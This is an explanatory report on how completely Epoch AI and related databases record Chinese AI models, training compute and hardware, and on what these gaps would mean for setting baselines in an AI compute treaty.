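# How fully Western AI compute databases record Chinese models and training runs

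## What do AI compute databases record, and what would a treaty take from them?

AI compute databases are public collections of figures on AI models, the computation used to train them, and the chips and data centres that performed it. Economists, journalists and governments use them to compare countries, most often the United States and China. The best-known ones come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that dates from 2021. No law requires anyone to report to it. Its staff compile the figures from research papers, company announcements, satellite images and financial accounts, and estimate those that these sources don't provide.

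The main quantity here is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Training compute interests governments because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because it requires chips and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of counting. Two states that wanted to limit AI development by agreement would need figures to start from, and a negotiator without access to the other side's records would probably turn to AI compute databases first. It would therefore matter in practice whether those databases cover China as well as they cover the United States.

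### The main trackers

Epoch AI counted 3,731 entries in the models database in late 2026 and describes the list as non-exhaustive. Each row is one model, with fields for the developer and its country, the release date, the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training sets), the amount of training data, the hardware and the training compute. Most comparisons between countries use only the notable models, which qualify through citations, cost, number of users, performance or historical importance.

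Epoch AI keeps a separate database of AI data centers, which covered 99 sites in November 2026, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI says its researchers learn of a site from the news or a company statement, find it on satellite images, and count the cooling units and the fans on each. They use the cooling to estimate the site's electrical power, and the power to estimate the number of chips. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. An older companion database lists more than 500 GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together.

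In its chip sales database, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips six designers have sold: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. Exact sales are mostly secret, so the researchers divide Nvidia's revenue by an estimated price per chip, and for Huawei they combine outside analysts' volume estimates.

These databases depend on one another. Epoch AI put its data centers database's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79. The world total in that calculation is also an estimate, taken from the chip sales database. When nobody knows which chips a building holds, the researchers infer them from a database of chip owners, which is also based on chip sales.

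### One set of records, many charts

Many readers see Epoch AI's figures in other publications. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), takes its count of notable models from Epoch AI, which lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. The same chapter also uses Epoch AI's data on training compute, chip performance and world computing capacity. Our World in Data, which publishes free statistics, uses a copy of the models database from 26 November 2026 for its interactive chart *Notable AI models*. The writer Dror Poleg adds up the same models' training compute by country in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

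The three resulting charts do not always match, but they draw on the same database and are not separate measurements. Stanford HAI used a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and credits a model to every country where one of its authors has an institution, so a joint project can count twice. Poleg divides such a model equally between the countries. A Chinese model that never entered the database is missing from all three charts. A model entered without a compute figure is left out of Poleg's sum and has no value on the Our World in Data compute chart. Leaving a model out of a country's total has the same effect as entering its compute as zero.

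The Federal Reserve (2025) put the American share of "global high-end AI compute" at 74 per cent and China's at 14. The data came from Epoch AI and, according to the notes beneath the chart, covered 10 to 20 per cent of worldwide capacity. The 74 per cent is therefore a share of what Epoch AI had recorded. It would hold for the world only if the unrecorded 80 to 90 per cent had the same split between countries, which is in doubt.

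The Federal Reserve note *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) is more careful, asking readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Its table shows recorded Chinese capacity rising 3 per cent, from 349 quintillion operations per second in December 2024 to 359 in July 2025, with no Chinese figures for the months between. Recorded American capacity rose about 52 per cent over the same period, from 919 to 1,401. Chinese construction may have nearly stopped, or public reporting of it may have, and recorded capacity would look the same either way. The July figures also work out at about 18 per cent for China, not 14, although both notes use Epoch AI data that run to July 2025. Revisions to the database, or a different choice of which systems to count, could account for the difference.

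*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also ranks the United States first and China second in computing performance. It is the study behind the clusters database, so the matching ranking gives a negotiator no independent evidence.

### Three ways to obtain a training compute figure

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the number into the database. Otherwise its researchers prefer to count operations, with a formula that works for most language models:

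C = 6 × active parameters × tokens

C is the training compute in FLOP. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which developers count training text, and text that the model reads twice counts twice. The formula counts only active parameters, the ones that a model uses to process each token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters for each token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of them. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more.

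The other direct route goes through the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. Runs fall short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI puts the usual utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

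Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The developer also reports that the run took 500 chips about three and a half days, or 300,000 seconds, and that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware estimate is 500 × 300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, which is also 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the true utilisation were 30 or 50 per cent, the hardware estimate would be 4.5 or 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, still close enough to be a useful check.

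The two estimates can be nearly as close for real models. For Llama 2-70B, which Meta documented unusually well, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10²³ from parameters and tokens. When documentation is thinner, Epoch AI has to assume more. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days (a V100-day is one V100, an older Nvidia chip, running for a day). To convert that into 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the number format, which affects a chip's peak speed. For the medical model MedBERT, the missing details about number format could alone change the estimate by a factor of four.

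Researchers use benchmark imputation for models whose developers publish neither set of inputs. They collect models with known training compute and known scores on standard tests, and for each test they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then use the curve to find the compute that would ordinarily produce the undocumented model's score. Using several tests gives a steadier estimate than using one, and the researchers can add whatever they know about the developer's hardware. If the developer had better methods than those used for the reference models, it would reach the same score with less compute, and the curve would overstate its training run. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency.

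Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to its entries, and each label stands for a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of about 31, so the top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "speculative", though charts commonly plot such estimates as single points.

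### What can be missing

Databases like these can have four different gaps, and a country may do well on one and badly on another.

The most obvious gap is a missing model. A database may have no entry for a system that a Chinese company trains for its own use or releases with little notice outside China.

A database can also list a model without recording its training compute. Epoch AI has training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38 per cent. The inputs needed to estimate compute are often missing too: 64 per cent of entries have a parameter count, 23 per cent a number of chips, 15 per cent a training time, and only 2 per cent the standard measure of utilisation. Many of these entries are for small or old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the largest recent ones. American secrecy is a serious part of the problem for those models. Stanford HAI lists OpenAI, Anthropic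 and Google among the developers that have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for some of their most resource-intensive models. It accepts that American models have used more compute than Chinese ones, but adds that the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated", because the American figures do not come from the developers.

Each compute figure in the models database covers the training that produced the released model. The database does not record experimental compute, which is used on the same chips for trial runs, failed runs and research on methods that didn't work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the closest substitute, estimates of the total computing capacity that leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models) combined. These estimates cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and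 SpaceXAI but no Chinese developers, so they cannot be used to compare Chinese and American experiments.

The databases may also miss the hardware itself. At 46 per cent coverage, the data centers database leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and the capacity it does list is disproportionately in the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, warns that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese, and attributes this to what open sources can verify. Chip sales and customs records can reveal some of the missing hardware, but they cannot show what anyone trained on it.

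### What a treaty would take

A baseline is the agreed set of starting figures from which a treaty's limits, cuts or ratios are calculated. A rule that each side must cut its stock of AI chips by a fifth can't be applied until the parties agree on the size of the stock. Some rules need no baseline. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator can apply that threshold to one model at a time without knowing how many others exceed it.

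An agreement on AI might limit the size of single training runs, the number of models above some compute threshold, or each country's stock of chips. For single runs, the natural reference point is the largest one on record. Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings lists the largest known run as that of Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A larger run would not change this entry if its developer kept it secret. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also listed more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Two of the gaps affect a count like this, since a model can be missing from the list or listed without a compute figure to show that it is above the threshold.

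National chip stock looks the most solid of the three, but the figure depends on which tracker a negotiator picks and what that tracker counts. Each side could find a favourable figure on Epoch AI's website alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The clusters data put China's share at 14 or 18 per cent. China ranks first if installations are counted instead of their speed. Stanford HAI, also using the clusters database, counts 85 public or part-public AI supercomputers in China by 2025, against 41 in North America.

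No known treaty in force limits training compute or chip stocks country by country, and no publicly known draft takes its baseline from these databases, though governments may be working on unpublished drafts. Epoch AI lists the Stanford AI Index, the UK government and major policy institutions among those who cite its research, but mentions no treaty body. A treaty based on the models database would have to specify the date of the copy it used, because Epoch AI updates the file daily and adds old models as well as new ones.

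## How many Chinese models do the databases find, and which do they miss?

A Chinese model enters Epoch AI's database only after someone at the institute has found it. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives the fullest account of how the staff search. Rahman, Owen and You wanted to list every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 prices. Their search is two years old, but Our World in Data still describes it as the method behind its chart *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which has data up to August 2026.

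### How Epoch AI searched in 2024

The researchers started with Papers With Code, a website that matched research papers with their code. They looked up the best model on every benchmark (a standard test of AI models) with more than 100 results, and every model with at least 1 billion parameters. They also searched Hugging Face, where developers post models for others to download, for models of that size with more than 100 downloads. They took further candidates from Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, and from Stanford University's lists of large models.

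They also searched the web in 15 languages other than English. For each language, they chose three to six keywords, used the search engines most popular with its speakers and read the first 100 results per keyword, going back to 2020. For Chinese, they used Google Translate to translate English terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model", then searched for the translations on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They listed every model mentioned in the results and checked whether each one's training had exceeded 10²³ FLOP. They also used SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards that rank language models on tests in Chinese, to find Chinese models that the database lacked.

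Last, the researchers tried to estimate each model's training compute, and they counted a model as confirmed if they could. If the published details were insufficient, they considered the model for a second table of models that might have passed the threshold. They left out models from before 2022, models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion data points, and models that were only fine-tuned (trained a little further) from an existing one. They judged the rest by hand, using clues such as the hardware or the model's abilities.

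Baidu was among Epoch AI's most productive sources and led it to many large models it had not known about. This improved the 2024 list, but it also means that Epoch AI's earlier records of Chinese models had been poor. Literature searches found nothing that the other methods had missed. This suggests that the list was close to complete for models with a research paper, but it is little evidence about models without one.

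### What the search found, and what it favoured

Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models: 43 American, 19 Chinese, 6 British and 13 from other countries or international teams. They listed another 86 in a separate table of unconfirmed models, so China's 23 per cent share is based on slightly less than half of the candidates. When they added the unconfirmed models to their ranking of developers, Alibaba and Anthropic both moved up, so sparse documentation had kept both Chinese and American models out of the confirmed count.

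Anyone could download 12 of the 19 Chinese models (63 per cent), compared with 42 per cent of the other 62 models. Chinese companies may have been more willing to let people download their models, but the difference could also arise if the search missed more of the closed models in China than elsewhere.

There is good reason to suspect that the search misses some Chinese models, because nearly every step works best for open and well-publicised ones. Hugging Face holds only models that someone has posted there, and Papers With Code only those with a paper. Leaderboards cover only models that can be accessed for testing, and web searches find those that journalists or press offices have written about. Developers of open models also tend to publish the parameter count and often the size of the training data, the two figures Epoch AI needs to count operations. A closed model is found only if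 it attracts attention, and even then it may end up in the unconfirmed table. One example is Tako, the chatbot ByteDance built for TikTok. The researchers were almost certain that it did not run on OpenAI's GPT-4, but they could not tell how much data or computation had gone into it.

Each of these routes is likely to miss a company that sells software to Chinese banks or factories, because it may have no reason to post its model, submit it to a leaderboard or write about it in English. Some developers have stronger reasons to stay silent, which the next section covers. Rahman and colleagues accept that laboratories may train large models without announcing them, and say they do not know how many.

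Language makes the problem worse. The Chinese search used three to six keywords with 100 results each, so it covered 300 to 600 results from a country with thousands of AI companies. Its quality also depended on how the keywords were translated. Chinese companies and newspapers usually write 大模型, literally "big model", but a machine translation of "large AI model" may produce a longer and rarer phrase. When the researchers reviewed company announcements directly, they chose Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Chinese companies.

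Epoch AI had already automated part of this work by the time it published the list in April 2024. The first version searched in five of the 15 languages each month, aiming to find any model within three months of its release. Epoch AI now describes a weekly search through Google's programming interface, supplemented by hand, which is a clear improvement on searching quarterly. It is unclear whether Google finds Chinese announcements as well as Baidu does, but the 2024 experience suggests that the choice of search engine is important.

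### A larger database, and a claim about the frontier

The full database held 2,361 models by 7 January 2025. To compare China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI kept 2,233 of them and classed 485 (22 per cent) as Chinese, meaning that at least one developer was headquartered in China. It used the full database because Chinese models had been less likely to count as notable.

Epoch AI describes the 2,233 as the models with both a release date and a compute figure. But only 1,429 models in the late-2026 database have compute figures, so unless Epoch AI has withdrawn hundreds of estimates, many of the 2,233 must have lacked one. It is safest to read the 485 as a count of Chinese models on record, with or without known compute. If China's share has stayed at 22 per cent, the database would now include about 800 Chinese models.

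In the same analysis, Epoch AI wrote that its team had made a special effort to find Chinese models, but that coverage "may still be worse for these models" because Chinese-language documents and websites are harder for the team to search. But it believed the problem was limited for frontier models, which it defines as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

If the databases record the largest training runs, a treaty that covers only those runs could work despite many gaps in the records of smaller ones. It seems reasonable to expect that they do, because a frontier run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money, and a company that has spent so much will usually want customers to know about the result. Some closed Chinese models are recorded. A chart by Stanford HAI includes compute estimates for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, neither of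 which is available for download.

The database alone cannot confirm this, because a model without a compute figure cannot rank among the top ten, even if its training run was the largest in the world. *70 Years of AI*, Malik's personal analysis of Epoch AI's 2026 data, finds that Chinese developers account for 4 per cent of frontier models and American developers for two-thirds. China's share of frontier models is therefore far below its share of all models. Chinese training runs may be smaller, which would fit China's difficulty in buying advanced chips. Some large Chinese runs may also be missing from the database or lack a compute figure, which would lower the share too.

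A few missing runs could also distort the growth trend. Epoch AI found that the training compute of China's ten largest models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for the rest of the world. For the single largest model at each point, the rates were 3.1-fold and 4.2-fold. Epoch AI reasonably concludes that the result does not depend much on how many models are counted. But when the trend is based on only ten models at a time, omitting two or three large, recent ones would make Chinese growth look slower than it was.

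### The rules for notable models

Once someone has found a Chinese model, it has to pass a second test to join the smaller list of notable models. Under the rules of Epoch AI, any entry needs reliable documentation that the model exists, that it learns from data and that somebody has actually trained it. To be notable it must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
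- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance;
- equal importance of some other kind, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

A cheaply trained model is more likely to fail the cost condition than any other. The floor is $1 million or one per cent of the highest training cost in the data, whichever is larger. Malik gives that highest cost as $388 million, so the floor is $3.9 million.

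Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on H100s with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold of the 2024 search. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40 per cent utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The run takes about 694,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and costs about $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The model would have qualified under the earlier cost floor of $1 million, but it falls below the current floor of $3.9 million. At the same prices, a developer would now need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to qualify on cost.

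The floor rises with each new spending record, and the largest runs on record are American, so a Chinese model can fall below the floor because of what an American company has spent. DeepSeek's disputed figure of about $5.6 million for its V3 model is not far above the present floor. A new model with that cost would fall below it once any developer had spent more than $560 million on a run. The condition also requires a cost estimate, and according to Malik only 7 per cent of the models have one.

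A model that was cheap to train can still qualify through citations, user numbers or benchmark results. Citations take years to build up, and a model without a paper may never collect them. User numbers are often secret, and they usually refer to an app rather than the model behind it. Leading a recognised benchmark is a more promising route. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The rule doesn't exclude benchmarks in Chinese, so a model could qualify by leading a recognised one.

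The last condition suits cheap models best. Epoch AI gives the example of a model on the "Pareto frontier" of cost-efficiency for an important task, which means that no other model is both cheaper and better. Many of the most interesting Chinese models would fit that description. But Epoch AI's staff decide which models qualify, and they can only judge those they know about and have had time to assess.

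Two other details of the rules affect the counts. For a family of related models, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute, so a developer that releases ten sizes of one model may get a single entry. Epoch AI's detailed documentation sets the citation threshold at 5,000, while the database's main page still gives 1,000. Changing the threshold can alter a country's total for a year even if its developers release nothing new that year.

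### How far the first counts fall short

Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but warns that less prominent ones can take months. The published counts suggest that the delay is longer for China, which would affect comparisons between countries more than a uniform delay would.

Stanford HAI's totals for 2025 are 30 notable models for China and 50 for the United States. Reporting on these totals, The Next Web (2026) wrote that China had doubled its output from 15 the year before. Fudan University also gives 15 for China in 2024, and 40 for the United States. Yet Stanford HAI states in its 2026 report that the number of releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025.

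China's count cannot have both doubled and fallen. Most likely, Epoch AI had recorded only 15 Chinese models from 2024 when Stanford HAI published its previous report, and has since added many more models from that year. Stanford HAI cautions that such additions make its yearly counts differ from one edition to the next. If releases did fall everywhere, the revised figures for 2024 must be at least 31 for China and 51 for the United States. Another Stanford HAI chart shows 98 notable models worldwide for 2024 and 95 for 2025, which fits a slight decline.

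On these figures, the Chinese count for 2024 has at least doubled since it was first published, while the American count may have risen by as little as 28 per cent. This is the best available evidence that Epoch AI finds, or recognises, Chinese models later than American ones. The evidence is indirect because it rests on one sentence in Stanford HAI's report, and changes to the notability rules could account for part of the revision. Still, the first figures for 2024 gave a ratio of American to Chinese models of nearly 3 to 1, compared with 5 to 3 in the 2025 figures. The 2025 figures come from a snapshot taken only six weeks after the end of the year, and they may well rise too.

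Models added late to the notable list may not be frontier models, so Epoch AI's belief about the frontier could still be right. Stanford HAI's chart of the organisations behind the notable models of 2025 gives a little more evidence. Half of its 20 entries are from mainland China. Alibaba leads these with 11 models, followed by DeepSeek and Tsinghua University with four each, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai with three each. Tencent, Huawei and StepFun do not appear. The chart probably stops at 20 organisations, and the last five have one model each, so the three absent companies had at most one each.

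Huawei, Tencent and StepFun are all serious developers. Rahman and colleagues named Huawei among the Chinese developers of large-scale models as early as 2024. 吕 (2026), in *中国大模型进化*, an article in the business newspaper Yicai on the evolution of China's large models, mentions Tencent's Hy 3 alongside new releases from Meta and xAI. It also quotes StepFun's chairman, who says foundation models have absolute priority in the company's investment. The article dates from July 2026, so it is weak evidence about 2025. The full database may also include models from these companies that don't count as notable. But if one of the companies had trained a frontier model in 2025 without publishing the details, the public counts would look much as they do now.

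### China's own counts

Chinese authorities publish far higher numbers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversees a filing procedure for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler registration with a local office. The regulator's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications or functions by 31 October 2026.

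Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives 796 filed services at the end of February 2026, 449 more than eight months earlier. Providers filed 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Those 446 services are about 15 times the 30 notable Chinese models that Stanford HAI counts for the same year.

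The services on the list are products that the public uses, and each may not be a separate model, so the list does not show that Epoch AI missed 416 models. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) notes that the list includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The 133 filings of September and October 2026 include three services that run on phones and one that interacts with users in a human-like way. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) describes the filings as "large model products", which a reader could easily take to mean separate large models.

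According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a generative AI product in China needs two filings, one for its algorithm and one for the service. So there is also a risk of counting many products twice if the two registers are added together.

Another Chinese figure is closer to a count of models. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, according to a tally from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Yicai Global (2025) attributes the data to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Neither report gives a minimum size for a "large" model or a rule for counting versions of the same model. A year later the same conference advertised 261 large models,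 counting only those on display.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Models with confirmed training compute above 10²³ FLOP | April 2024 | 19 of 81 |
| Epoch AI | Models of any size in the full database | January 2025 | 485 of 2,233 |
| China Daily | "Large models" released | July 2025 | 1,509 of 3,755 |
| Stanford HAI | Notable models released in 2025 | February 2026 | 30 |
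| Cyberspace Administration of China | Filed generative AI services | October 2026 | 1,245 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registered applications or functions | October 2026 | 955 |

The conference tally includes 1,509 Chinese models, 3.1 times the 485 in Epoch AI's database six months earlier. For the rest of the world it includes 2,246, only 1.3 times Epoch AI's 1,748. Epoch AI might be missing a large part of China's output, or the Chinese institute might have counted every version of a domestic model but only the better-known foreign ones. Both are probably true to some degree, since compilers tend to know their own country best. Without the institute's list of names, nobody can tell how much each contributes to the gap.

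### Services, versions and training runs

Even perfect lists would give different totals, because one training run can lead to many models and services. Suppose a company trains a large base model, fine-tunes it into a chatbot and a coding assistant, and files each as a separate public service. Two other firms download the base model, adapt it and file services of their own. Fifty more firms connect their apps to the chatbot. After one large training run and a handful of small ones, Epoch AI might list a single model, while the regulator would have four filed services and 50 registered applications. A count of "large models" could range from one to five, depending on which versions it counts separately.

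The error can also run the other way. If a company trained three models from scratch over two years and put each in turn behind the same chatbot, Epoch AI could list three models where the regulator has one service. No fixed ratio converts one kind of count into another, and a ratio that held for one company or year would probably not hold for the next.

For an agreement on training compute, the relevant number is how many runs exceeded a given size. That number cannot be worked out from the regulator's notice, which contains no compute figures. The filing duty also applies only to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so a model that a company trains only for use in its own factories would presumably not have to appear on the list, however large the run.

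## What do Chinese developers disclose about compute, and what discourages them?

Without compute figures from the regulator, outsiders depend on what developers choose to reveal. Most leading Chinese developers disclosed the active parameters and training tokens of a main 2025 model, usually in a technical report that came with a free download. They revealed much less about their chips.

### What six developers published

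The table lists what six leading developers disclosed about one 2025 model each in their own reports or announcements. The last column gives the training compute an outsider can calculate as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model and developer | Free to download | Active and total parameters | Tokens | Chips | GPU-hours | Cost | Resulting compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Alibaba | Yes | 22 of 235 billion | 36 trillion | No | No | No | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
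| Kimi K2, Moonshot | Yes | 32 billion of 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | H800, no number | No | No | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GLM-4.5, Z.ai | Yes | 32 of 355 billion | 23 trillion | No | No | No | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MiniMax-M1, MiniMax | Yes | 46 of 456 billion | 7.5 trillion, one stage only | 512 H800s, last stage only | About 258,000, last stage only | $534,700, last stage only | Incomplete |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, Tencent | No | 56 of 560 billion | 16 trillion | No | No | No | 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
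| Doubao-1.5-pro, ByteDance | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |

Anyone can quickly calculate the compute for four of the six models, and all four are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the six developers published the number of chips, the GPU-hours or the cost for the whole of training, so readers cannot check those four results against the hardware. DeepSeek's report on V3, discussed in the next section, disclosed more than the reports on any of these six models.

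MiniMax reported using 512 H800s (an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market) for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at about $2.07 an hour. The arithmetic is consistent, but the figures are easy to misread because they cover only reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores. They leave out the much longer training of the base model.

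Developers sometimes document their closed models. Tencent did not release Hunyuan-TurboS for download but described it as fully as Alibaba described Qwen3. ByteDance did not disclose the size of Doubao-1.5-pro, but it did for a related reasoning model, Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active.

Outsiders can check part of a developer's account, including the parameter count, by downloading an open model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes the internal structure of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 from its configuration file, down to the types of its 93 layers. But the files don't normally show which chips a model was trained on or how many tokens were used, so outsiders have to take the developer's word for the token count.

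### Is secrecy about compute a Chinese trait?

The best comparison across countries is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two team members independently scored each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and settled disagreements by discussion. Nine of the indicators concern compute:

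- compute used in the final training run;
- compute used including research and experiments;
- duration of the final run;
- number and type of chips;
- who provided the computing;
- energy use;
- carbon emissions;
- water use;
- how the company divides its compute between teams.

IBM and Writer, two American companies that sell to businesses, scored 100 per cent on compute. DeepSeek came third with 44 per cent, for disclosing the duration, the chips, the provider and how it divided compute between teams. Meta scored 22 per cent. Alibaba, Google, Amazon and xAI each scored 11 per cent, and OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero.

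Together, the two Chinese companies earned 5 of 18 possible points and the nine American ones 23 of 81, or 28 per cent for each group. IBM and Writer account for 18 of the 23 American points, and neither builds the largest models. The six American companies that compete at or near the frontier (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) average 9 per cent, slightly less than Alibaba alone. Wan and colleagues also note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most.

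These scores are a rough guide to what a database can use. Alibaba, Google, Amazon and xAI each earned their single point for saying that they own the computers they train on, which doesn't help anyone estimate how much compute they used. Alibaba also publishes its models' parameter and training token counts, which the index scores under other headings. Epoch AI can therefore calculate the compute of Alibaba's Qwen3 but has to guess the compute of OpenAI's o3, although the two companies' scores are only 11 points apart.

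Meta's score, by contrast, understates how much it discloses. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta publishes GPU-hours and the type of chip for each release of its Llama models. That is nearly everything a hardware estimate needs, but Meta received no point on the duration indicator, which also requires the length of the run in days or weeks.

Two Chinese companies are a small sample, and they may be more open than most. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, did not respond to the researchers. Baidu declined to take part, but so did Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The index does not score ByteDance or Tencent.

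Other evidence suggests that developers everywhere are secretive about compute. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public offices, 39 models averaged 97 per cent for documentation of their architecture and 11.5 per cent for documentation of compute and energy. OpenAI omitted GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its 2023 report, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that public transparency has in some respects declined as the products have become more sophisticated. The Israeli company AI21 Labs told the index's researchers in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its main model, but gave no figure in 2025.

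So large commercial developers in both countries tend to be secretive about compute. Since the leading American models are nearly all closed, the public record of the largest recent runs is probably worse for the United States than for China. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies now see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, which would apply equally to American and Chinese developers.

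### Tokens but not chips

Chinese developers seem to disclose unusually little about their hardware. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 models or groups of models with released weights, counting only what the developers had disclosed about pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training). Ten of the entries are versions of Qwen or DeepSeek. All ten earn the point for disclosing the size of the training data, but only DeepSeek-V3 earns the point for the number and type of chips. Of the other 17 entries in the same open-weight group, 13 earn the data point and 8 earn the chip point.

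The numbers are small, and some Western models don't earn the hardware point either, including every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models. Still, if Chinese developers were simply careless about documentation, they would probably leave out token counts too.

DeepSeek was open about its hardware for one generation of models. Islam and Zaman give its early models 6 points out of 24, V3 5, V3.2 4 and V4-Flash, released in 2026, only 3. V3.2 lost the point for chips. The scores of the American models Llama, Gemma and Phi also fell overall, while Qwen's fell from 5 to 3 and then recovered.

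None of the 27 entries in the open-weight group earns the point for training compute, partly because the rule is strict. Meta stated a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1, which a database can use, but it scored zero because it did not explain how it had measured or estimated the figure.

### Why a company might not name its chips

Chinese supercomputer owners have had reason to avoid publicity for a decade. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres to its Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply American technology to the foreign organisations on this list. The notice named two of their machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which contained American processors. Both had ranked first on the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers based on results that owners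 submit voluntarily.

In June 2019 the department added Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, and cited the company's own public statements about military uses of its machines. It added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021. Around that time China reportedly completed two machines that would have been among the fastest in the world, but neither has appeared on the Top500. By 2022 China had in effect withdrawn from the list. The number of Chinese systems on it fell from 173 in June 2022 to 63 in November 2024, as old machines dropped off and few new ones replaced them.

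The timing suggests that Chinese owners stopped submitting because of the sanctions. The American government would probably have learned of such large machines anyway, so staying off the list may have protected the owners very little. But a listing brought only prestige, and even a small risk of losing access to American chips could outweigh that.

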